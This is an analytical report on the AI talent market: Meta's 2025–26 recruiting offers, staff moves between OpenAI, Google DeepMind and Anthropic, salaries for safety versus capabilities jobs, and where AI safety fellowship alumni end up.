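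AI meets the first condition because a researcher who improves the models behind ChatGPT reaches almost a billion users. To show how AI might meet the second, Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. A second very good researcher is little help, because that person gets the same two insights. If each insight were worth $30 million (an invented figure), a lab that already had one very good researcher would pay up to $30 million for the best one, who would add a third insight, and nothing for another very good one. The best researcher could therefore ask for a very large sum despite getting only 50% more insights than a very good one.

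The example assumes that the very good researchers all learn the same things. If the second one had different strengths and found the third insight, the lab would not need the star. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers have different strengths and that it knows of no good way to measure their quality, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Trade secrets could explain part of the gap. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab knows the results of experiments that would be very expensive for a competitor to repeat. This fits Meta's choices, since all eleven people in the memo came from companies and seven came from OpenAI. If Meta was paying for this knowledge, it would also lose less when a recruit left early, because its other staff would keep what they had learned. Some of the best-paid recruits may also have been paid partly to lead other people, since Wang had run a company and Pang had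 run a large team.

A race between companies can push offers even higher. If a company values winning at $10 trillion and thinks one recruit would raise its chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point, the recruit is worth $1 billion to it. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a company could justify almost any offer this way, and it might be overestimating how much individual researchers matter. The spending may also do society little good, because if two rivals each hire a star to get ahead of the other, their relative positions may not change.

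The superstar effect explains unequal pay better than it explains why offers jumped in a single summer. Meta's fear of being left behind is a better explanation for the timing.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Meta also recruited from two companies with ties to safety research. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it after leaving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Zuckerberg had agreed to buy NFDG, the venture capital firm that Gross and Friedman founded, so what Gross gained by moving is hard to compare with a salary.

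Gross was an investor and executive, so the company lost a leader but not a safety researcher when he left. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia decided to invest in the company and to expand the company's computing power about tenfold, according to Huxiu's *Lilian Weng Returns to OpenAI, Nvidia Bets on Ilya* (2026), an article in Chinese. Outsiders going by public clues think the company is looking for a new way for models to learn. If they are right, much of its research is capabilities work, despite the company's name.

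Thinking Machines lost more people. Murati had five co-founders, including Lilian Weng, a former head of safety at OpenAI. Tulloch left first, in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, Zoph reportedly after Murati dismissed him. Metz moved to Meta in August, his third frontier lab in eight months according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

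The Next Web wrote in April that Thinking Machines had lost most of the team it was built around. By the end of July, four of its co-founders, a majority, had left. But only 13 of its 42 founding staff had gone by then, according to Huxiu's *Lilian Weng Reportedly Returns to OpenAI* (2026, in Chinese). Three of the four departing co-founders went first to OpenAI, so Meta's money explains only some of the losses.

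Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines. In July 2026 she said she was leaving because stress and overwork had harmed her health. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). She had earlier built OpenAI's Safety Systems team, which had more than 80 people when she left in 2024 (Ifeng, *48 Hours after Resigning, Lilian Weng Joins OpenAI*, 2026).

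That is mainly capabilities work, although someone with Weng's background may also make it safer. Huxiu suggests that she wanted a role with clearer limits than a co-founder's, and notes that her research had already turned towards self-improvement. She clearly moved from safety to capabilities, but none of these accounts reports her pay, and there is little evidence that money was the reason.

### Offers to safety researchers

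No published report seems to describe a nine-figure offer for safety work. Scale AI had a Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, and Kan and colleagues say Meta invested in Scale partly to get the lab's best people. Their pay at Meta is not public, and the name of their old lab does not show whether they still do safety work.

In June 2026 Meta hired specialists from Virtue AI, a safety and security startup, including its founders. Jeon (2026), in the Korean-language article *Meta Dismisses AI Safety Experts Three Months after Hiring Them*, identified the founders as Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. By early October Meta was letting the Virtue AI recruits go. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported that Meta's spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety.

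Large offers to safety researchers may have gone unnoticed, but there are reasons to expect companies to offer them less than they offer capabilities researchers. A better safety method can also reach a billion users, but much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company that paid for it. Companies publish much of their safety research, which leaves fewer secrets for a rival to buy. A company that believes it is in a race will offer the most to people who can help it move faster. On the other hand, if an accident or a regulator could force a product off the market, preventing that might be worth as much to a company as a more capable model.

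If safety researchers did not receive comparable offers, the campaign widened the pay gap between capabilities and safety work for the few people able to lead either. It did not directly affect most safety researchers, whose ordinary salaries are far lower and whom Meta was not trying to recruit.

The campaign's effect on the total amount of capabilities work is harder to judge. Most of the recruits whose previous work is known had already been building models for other companies, so hiring them mainly moved that work to Meta. Meta also cut about 600 jobs in fundamental AI research and infrastructure in October 2025. But in April 2026 its new division released a model, Muse Spark, which gave the leading labs another competitor. More competition may leave safety staff at every company, including those that lost nobody to Meta, with less time to test a model before release.

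## Staff moves between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Most people who move between frontier labs never receive an offer that makes the news, but two firms have tried to count their moves from public career information. Both found Anthropic doing best. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The counts also depend on how large each company is and how fast it is growing, so they don't simply measure a preference for a safer company. Correcting for size and growth makes Anthropic's lead a good deal smaller.

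### Two counts of who stays and who leaves

In May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of people hired by Anthropic still worked there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

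SignalFire based its retention rates on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. It could not separate Meta's AI staff from the company's other employees, so the 64% retention rate covers all of Meta.

The retention figure for Anthropic rests on few people. It covers those who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. If the group numbered about 100, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind amounts to two people. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance, although the period measured includes Sam Altman's dismissal and the departures from the Superalignment team. Three months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer AI labs out of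 its ranking of how long engineers stay because their records were still too short.

The second count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that sells information about technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. Zeki included research scientists, research engineers, machine learning engineers and similar staff, and excluded managers, interns and non-technical staff such as salespeople. Its figures are therefore more relevant to who builds AI systems than a count of all employees would be.

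Zeki reports the ratio of people a company hires to people who leave in the same period. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

The figures at the start and end of DeepMind's decline may both be unreliable. Google merged its other main AI research group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted the transferred staff as arrivals, DeepMind's starting figure was too high. The later figure covers at most two months, because Zeki compiled the data before the quarter ended, and several senior researchers left in August.

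### Correcting for size

Suppose lab A has 1,000 staff and lab B has 250. In one year, 40 people move from A to B and 5 move from B to A. The raw ratio is 8 to 1 in B's favour, but A had four times as many people who could have left. Adjusted for staff size, the ratio is only 2 to 1, because 4% of A's staff moved to B and 2% of B's staff moved to A.

SignalFire does not say whether its ratios are raw or per head. "8 times more likely" describes one person's chance of moving, which would make it a ratio per head. However, SignalFire also says that some of the imbalance with DeepMind was to be expected because DeepMind has a larger team. Team size would be irrelevant if SignalFire had already corrected for it, so the ratios are more likely raw.

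In that case, the preference for Anthropic over OpenAI was much weaker than 8 to 1. Pasricha reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. OpenAI was 4.4 times as large as Anthropic early in the year and 2.6 times as large near the end. Dividing 8 by those numbers gives a ratio per head of 1.8 to 3.1. The correction is rough, because the headcounts include non-engineers and cover only one of the two years that SignalFire studied. Fortune also gives a lower estimate of Anthropic's size, below 200 in late 2023, which would make the ratio about 2.

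Even 2 to 1 is a real advantage for Anthropic. OpenAI also had vacancies for people who wanted to move there from Anthropic, since it added about 395 staff that year, compared with about 215 at Anthropic.

### Correcting for growth

A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are no more likely to stay than staff elsewhere. If two companies each start the year with 100 people and lose 10, their staff are equally likely to leave. But if one hires 30 people, it grows by 20% and its ratio is 3, while if the other hires 160, it grows by 150% and its ratio is 16.

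The number of departures can be worked out from the growth rate and the ratio. If D people leave and the ratio is R, then R × D people arrive, and the company grows by (R − 1) × D. Dividing by the number of staff at the start of the year gives

yearly exit rate = growth ÷ (R − 1)

Nolan gives Zeki's estimates of how much each company's research and engineering staff has grown per year since 2022. For Anthropic, the calculation is 152% ÷ 21, or about 7%.

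| Company | Yearly growth | Arrivals per departure | Exits as a share of opening staff | Exits as a share of average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 | about 27% | about 24% |

Some of those who leave will have arrived during the year, so the last column uses the midpoint between opening and closing headcount.

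These exit rates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025 alone. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by 60% in 2025, its exit rate was about 13%, not 21%. The DeepMind estimate is the least reliable. When a company hires two people for each one who leaves, its exit rate equals its growth rate, so if DeepMind grew by only 10% in the past year, only 10% of its staff left.

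SignalFire's hiring ratios are very different from Zeki's. In August 2025 it estimated that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one who left, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to OODA Loop. At the growth rate in the table, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that the number of people leaving Anthropic in a year equalled 90% of its staff at the start of that year. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic kept 80% of its earlier recruits for two years. SignalFire counts software engineers of all kinds and Zeki counts mainly researchers and AI specialists, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Zeki's figure fits better with SignalFire's retention rate, which implies that about a tenth of staff left each year.

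Two of Zeki's other findings are percentages, so they don't establish that DeepMind is hiring fewer people or losing specialists overall. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. If companies in the region together hired 2.6 times as many people in the later period, DeepMind hired as many as before. Zeki also found that 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

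### Publication limits and product work at DeepMind

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that the reasons included rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

DeepMind has also made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it especially hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing. The difficulty of publishing work on weaknesses matters for safety because finding faults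 in models is a large part of what safety researchers do.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's staffing figures worsened as it tightened these rules. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules were the cause, because Meta was running its recruiting campaign and Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching their listings in the same period.

Other researchers were unhappy about the growing emphasis on Gemini, Google's main AI model. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, adding that Google then asked them to build products. One example is the team behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within the previous year, some to Gemini.

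Dislike of commercial work does not seem to have been the main reason for leaving, however, because 60% of all leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which all sell or build products on their models, rather than to universities or research startups. Frustration may have made these people willing to move without determining where they went. Some other leavers started companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, and Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

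DeepMind's non-compete clauses also slow departures to rivals. Nolan explains that researchers reportedly receive their normal salary during the six to twelve months they must wait, so they lose time but little pay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost no such clauses, so they mainly affect staff elsewhere, including at DeepMind's London headquarters.

Non-competes may also distort the counts. Someone on paid leave might still list DeepMind as their employer, which would raise its apparent retention rate, and a departure that Zeki recorded in 2026 could reflect a decision made in 2025. A clause that bars only work for competitors could encourage researchers to do safety work outside the frontier labs, because they could join a university or a government institute at once but would have to wait a year to join Anthropic.

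### What draws people to Anthropic

One attraction has been shares that might rise steeply when the company listed. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic and OpenAI could offer more potential gain than companies that were already listed. This would help explain why people left DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, listed long ago. It explains moves from OpenAI to Anthropic less well, because OpenAI offered unlisted shares too. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so new recruits can no longer get shares before the listing. If DeepMind researchers keep moving to Anthropic at the same rate in 2027, the prospect of a listing was probably not the main reason for the earlier moves.

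It is also unclear whether money explains the best-known moves. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left for OpenAI. Neither gave a public reason. Fortune (2026) called money the simplest explanation but noted that both were already extremely well paid. It also reported that Anthropic planned to do more work in biology, which would suit Jumper.

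Research freedom may also attract staff. SignalFire reports that employees described Anthropic as open to debate, with plenty of autonomy and no pressure to become managers. But it gives no comparable measure for OpenAI or DeepMind, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic offers more freedom. SignalFire also suggests that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and Claude was popular with programmers. People may simply prefer to join whichever company seems to be winning.

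Anthropic's reputation for safety also attracts staff. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI is the clearest case, because he explained his objections when he left. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of this reputation, according to The State of AI, but resigned later that year. Anthropic itself credits its mission. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, a recruiting manager at Anthropic, says the company will turn away even excellent candidates who do not share its values. The article reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted them, compared with 95% in sales and related roles, perhaps because the sales candidates had fewer competing offers.

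Lewis had an interest in describing the company this way. The offers that Anthropic's staff turned down are better evidence. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway (OODA Loop). OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of over $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's new company. But Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, because they held shares that were rising quickly in value.

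Anthropic appears to pay more than its rivals, though it should be able to pay less if most recruits valued the mission highly. The Next Web describes Anthropic's salaries as the highest in AI, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that its staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month. This is evidence against the idea that most people join for the mission, but it is not decisive, because a company has to pay enough to attract the least committed person it needs to hire. According to Axios, Anthropic does not negotiate individual offers, so a recruit who would have accepted half as much still receives the standard offer.

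Meta also attracted almost as many DeepMind leavers as Anthropic did, without a comparable reputation for safety, so safety can explain only some of the moves. It probably tips the decision for a minority of those who move, and matters more to people choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, where the pay and the work are similar. Nobody has published a survey of movers that would test this.

### A safety reputation can staff capabilities work

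Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety staff from capabilities staff. Titles such as "research scientist" and "member of technical staff", which Zeki includes, cover both. A net flow of researchers to Anthropic is therefore not the same as a net flow into safety work, even if they all moved because of safety concerns.

Anthropic needs many people for capabilities work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing for investors that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. If he is right, a researcher who joins because Anthropic takes the dangers of AI seriously may spend their days speeding up the development that worries them.

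The effect of a move on safety depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. Someone who leaves a Gemini team to train Claude was already doing capabilities work at a frontier lab, so the move adds little to the total amount of that work and mainly affects which company is ahead. That could be good for safety if Anthropic is more careful with a lead than DeepMind would be, or bad if a closer race makes all the labs hurry. The move also leaves DeepMind with one fewer employee who might have objected to a risky release.

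The case is different for someone who has never worked on frontier models. SignalFire found that AI labs also recruit heavily from Amazon, Microsoft and the payments company Stripe. If a Stripe engineer would refuse to build frontier AI for OpenAI but agrees to build it for Anthropic, Anthropic's reputation for safety has added a person to capabilities work. The same applies to a researcher who would otherwise have joined a safety nonprofit.

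Counts of moves between labs could mislead because they don't show whether people change the kind of work they do. If 100 people moved to Anthropic, and 30 of them did safety work before the move but 25 did afterwards, SignalFire and Zeki would record 100 arrivals at the lab with the strongest reputation for safety, although the number of safety researchers had fallen by five. They would record the same 100 arrivals if that number had risen by 20. A researcher could measure the change by comparing what several hundred movers published or listed on their profiles before and after they changed jobs. The main difficulty would be that people at frontier labs publish less than they used to, and capabilities staff probably publish least of all.

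### Growth and a founding culture

A company that grows by 152% in a year goes from 100 people to 252. Even if nobody leaves, 152 of the 252, or 60%, have been there for less than a year. After a second year of the same growth it has 635 people, and the original 100 make up 16%. Anthropic's total headcount has grown similarly, from about 2,300 in late 2025, according to Fortune, to about 5,300 when it listed a year later, so more than half of its employees had arrived in between. Many of the newcomers work in sales and customer support, but Zeki's growth rate excludes such jobs.

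Anthropic's early staff joined a small company with uncertain prospects, and some had left OpenAI over safety. Later recruits joined one of the most valuable companies in the world, so their motives were probably different. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's staff trusted that "everyone else there is working for the right reason", according to Fortune (2026). By August, Axios had reported that he worried new recruits came for the money.

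Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is some evidence that the company saw a problem. One applicant told Axios that, in the scenario, the stock fell because the company had given up its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Two former employees said the question was not part of interviews when they were there, although posts on an anonymous workplace site mention it as early as 2025. One person wrote there that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that they thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies, which makes a rehearsed answer more likely.

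Rapid growth also affects who selects new hires. Lewis told SignalFire that Anthropic's interviewers must complete several stages of training but need only 30 days at the company. When most of the staff are new, interviewers may be judging whether candidates fit a culture that the interviewers have barely seen themselves.

Anthropic grew from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, then reduced its hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research, which quotes Amodei as saying in November 2024, "Talent density beats talent mass." He was talking about ability, however, and a company's values can change even if its standards for ability stay high.

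None of this proves that the culture has weakened, since new staff may adopt the values of those around them. Anthropic's leaders have also made decisions that seem to put caution before revenue. The company lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defence. But Axios doubts that these decisions cost Anthropic money overall, since Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store after the dispute with the military. The decisions are also weak evidence of what the other 5,000 staff believe, because senior managers made them.

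Anthropic could measure dilution fairly easily by asking every recruit the same questions in their first week. The job would have had almost no time to change anyone's mind, so a difference between one year's recruits and the next's would show that the company was attracting different people.

Growth can weaken a company's safety culture even if its values stay the same. An engineer who is worried about a model can go directly to a founder at a company of 85 people, but at one of several thousand has to go through managers who have their own deadlines. Fortune reports that Amodei can no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, and relies on fortnightly talks to the whole staff to keep the mission clear. Staff learn from these talks what the chief executive thinks, but he also needs a reliable way to hear their concerns.

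## Pay and openings in AI safety work, and where trainees go

Job postings from 2026 allow a rough comparison of pay at frontier labs, nonprofits, government institutes and universities, partly because California requires employers to state a salary range. The ranges leave out equity, and many are wide because one posting covers several levels of seniority.

### Salaries for safety and capabilities work

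Some jobs are easy to classify as capabilities or safety work. At Anthropic, the team behind *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* trains the company's main models, which is capabilities work. Its safety jobs include *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, for people who study how models arrive at their answers, and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, for people who test whether safety techniques hold up. At OpenAI, a *Researcher, Misalignment Research* would design demonstrations of how AI systems could go badly wrong. A *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* improves the models behind ChatGPT, and an *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) prepares the data that models learn from.

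Other jobs combine safety and capabilities work. Anthropic advertised for a scientist to work on reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer, and hoped for improvements "in both model capabilities and safety".

Outside the labs, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether frontier models pose a serious threat, was hiring technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* was a British government job studying whether tests of AI models remain reliable when the models can detect that they are being tested. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised fixed-term posts for research associates. These were general research posts, but they are included as a guide to university pay because they pay about what a university would pay a postdoc.

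| Employer | Job | Kind of work | Yearly salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Training data | Capabilities | $445,000–$555,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Post-training | Capabilities | $295,000–$555,000 | Yes |
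| OpenAI | Misalignment | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR | Technical staff | Safety | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| AI Security Institute | Model transparency | Safety | £85,000–£95,000 (roughly $110,000–$130,000) | No |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Research associate | General research | £45,505–£51,465 (roughly $60,000–$70,000) | No |

Anthropic has the same salary range for interpretability researchers and pretraining engineers, so doing safety work does not in itself mean lower pay. Alignment researchers also start at $350,000, but their maximum is much lower. The pattern was similar in January 2026, when Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* and a job related to interpretability both paid $340,000 to $425,000, while alignment researchers were offered $315,000 to $340,000. By March, Anthropic had raised the top of the alignment range by almost half. A copy of its *Research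 Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) shows that the range was still the same at the end of June.

Salaries for OpenAI's capabilities jobs differ more from each other than they do, on average, from salaries for its safety jobs. The lowest salary for the training-data job equals the highest for misalignment research, even though OpenAI wanted at least four years' relevant experience for the misalignment job. A second OpenAI safety job had the same range as misalignment research. But OpenAI offered only $250,000 to $380,000 for one capabilities job, on agents, and $380,000 to $500,000 for another. Capabilities work at the two labs therefore seems to pay modestly more than safety work, mostly at the senior end. A handful of postings isn't enough to establish how much more, and the ranges don't show what most recruits are paid.

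The differences between employers are larger. The midpoint of METR's range is about $394,000, while the AI Security Institute pays about a third as much and the Alan Turing Institute about a sixth. METR's midpoint falls between OpenAI's for misalignment research ($370,000) and Anthropic's for alignment ($425,000). On its *Careers* page, METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and in its posting for technical staff it says it may pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum. By August it was offering up to $579,000 for a security engineer, according to a copy of its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* posting.

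Some of that gap exists because most technical jobs pay less in London than in California. Judging by METR's pay, the rest probably has more to do with who funds the employer than with whether the work is safety. A nonprofit with generous donors can match a frontier lab's salaries, but an employer on a civil service pay scale has much less room to do so. The AI Security Institute has to add a "technical allowance" that nearly doubles the basic civil service salary for this job.

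### Equity and the pay gap

Frontier labs are the only employers in the table that offer equity. Epoch AI roughly estimates that many frontier lab researchers receive $1 million a year in total pay. A METR researcher on $400,000 who could earn $1 million at a lab gives up $600,000 a year, almost all of it in shares. METR matches pension savings of up to 8% of salary. The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of basic pay to a pension, but this is only about £13,000 for the job in the table.

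The largest pay gap is therefore between frontier labs and everyone else. A safety researcher who wants more money can move to a lab and still do safety work. However, neither lab publishes equity grants by team, so safety and capabilities staff could receive very different amounts of equity without any job posting showing it. The nine-figure pay packages of 2025 would not have appeared in a table like this one either.

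The gap is also large for beginners. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer — Early Career Cohort* (2026) posting offered $295,000 plus equity. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, and covers housing and meals.

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. This looks like a compensating differential, where people accept lower pay for work they value. But some of them may have been thinking of the career benefits, and they answered after they knew how the programme had turned out for them.

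### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people were doing technical AI safety work full time in 2025, and about 500 were in non-technical roles such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Such counts probably miss academics who work on safety part of the time.

MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. That would be around 360 people, or about a third of McAleese's total. Such a large share for one programme suggests that McAleese's total was somewhat low or has since grown, or that MATS counts some jobs as safety that McAleese would not. A total between 1,000 and 2,000 fits both sources.

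The field is so small that a few dozen people changing jobs can matter. If a frontier lab hired 50 technical safety researchers from nonprofits, they would equal about a twelfth of all the technical staff McAleese counted, a total that includes people already at labs.

### Few openings for beginners

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every vacancy listed on 17 June 2026 by eight safety organisations with public hiring systems. Only about four of the 69 jobs (6%) counted as open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title contained a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles.

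The other half gave no clear sign of seniority, and some may be open to beginners. The senior titles include "Chief of Staff" and "Director", so the count covers more than research jobs. The eight organisations are a small part of the field, and vacancies on one day understate the number of jobs in a year. If each job stayed open for three months, four vacancies at a time would mean about 16 a year. But MATS alone has trained more than 100 people a year on average, so even several times as many jobs would leave many trainees competing for each one.

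Interviews with employers help explain the shortage. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors. An organisation may have the money for five more people but only one person able to train them. Such an organisation hires people who need little supervision and relies heavily on recommendations from people it trusts, because a bad hire would take up supervisors' limited time.

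AI tools make this worse for beginners. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. These employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Junior programming jobs have also declined across the technology industry, and AI is only one cause in both cases.

These are impressions that MATS, a training organisation, formed from a small number of conversations, and it stands to benefit from the view that the field needs better training. Still, the employers' accounts are consistent with the vacancies. For example, METR wanted at least eight years' experience for a job managing its cloud computing systems.

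The employers distinguished research on new safety methods from building those methods into products, where a change that makes a model refuse harmful requests must not make it worse at coding. Frontier labs present a different obstacle because they fill many of these product jobs from their own engineering staff. Some people therefore move from capabilities work to safety work without changing employer, and counts of moves between companies don't include them.

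If a shortage of supervisors is what limits hiring, more donations will not quickly create junior jobs. Higher salaries might add supervisors by persuading senior people to leave labs, or might only move senior staff from one safety nonprofit to another. A trainee who can't find a safety job has skills that other AI companies will pay for.

### What happens to trainees

In its 2024 survey, MATS found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. About 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29% were doing research independently. Only 1.4% said they were working on capabilities.

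That 1.4% was one person out of 72. Because the numbers are so small, including two more alumni who worked on capabilities but answered late would nearly triple the share, to three in 74, or 4.1%. MATS argues that this would be misleading because it also left out other alumni who answered late.

Non-response matters more, since the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni and about 85 people did not answer. Someone who has left the field has less reason to fill in a survey from a safety programme, and someone working on capabilities might prefer not to. If only half of the 85 were doing alignment work, the share among all alumni would be about 63%. If a tenth of the 85 were working on capabilities, that share would be about 6%.

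The respondents also classified themselves, and those on safety teams at frontier labs generally chose "alignment/control", though some ticked capabilities as well. Independent research can mean anything from a well-funded project to a few months between jobs. One respondent found short-term grants too stressful and had spent years applying for safety jobs. Another was about to join Anthropic to do safety research and listed "savings" among the reasons.

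An advertisement for the 2026 programme gives a more recent figure of 80% in safety or security, but no definition or method. The figure agrees with the survey, but both come from an organisation that needs applicants and donors.

An independent researcher examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams. The researcher made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. The share doing capabilities work may be different. Several of the programmes train people in policy, and one trains journalists, so some of the 30 may work in policy or communications. The estimate also leaves out any fellows doing capabilities work at companies that are not frontier labs.

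The same profiles show that finding a place in the field can take more than one fellowship. About 11% of the fellows went on to another one, and for one programme, ERA, the figure was 20%. A second fellowship may be good training, or people may take one because there are no jobs.

None of these figures has a comparison group. People who apply to a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, and many would have done so anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants whom the programme narrowly rejected. If 80% of the fellows and 65% of the rejected applicants worked in safety three years later, that would suggest the fellowship raised the share by about 15 percentage points. The interviews with employers suggest that a fellowship does help, because it gives trusted researchers several months to observe a candidate.

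### Does safety training feed capabilities work?

Some critics believe that safety fellowships do harm by supplying people to the companies that build dangerous systems. Fellows learn to run experiments on language models and meet mentors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also helps prepare them for capabilities jobs.

Defenders point to where alumni go. A MATS organiser has said that, in the programme's long-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni are in safety, about 10% would be in capabilities, roughly seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Definitions may differ, but one would expect such a gap if alumni working on capabilities had been less likely to answer the survey, or if some alumni moved into capabilities later.

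A second defence is that few people work on safety. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities staff grow by 5% and safety staff by 50%, and the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. These numbers are invented, and an even split is much worse than any estimate for MATS. If a new person contributes more in a small field than in a crowded one, the programme does good overall.

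The argument depends on the assumption that only the balance between the two groups matters. But if AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, 500 more capabilities researchers would get it there sooner, and safety researchers would have less time to prepare, however many of them there were.

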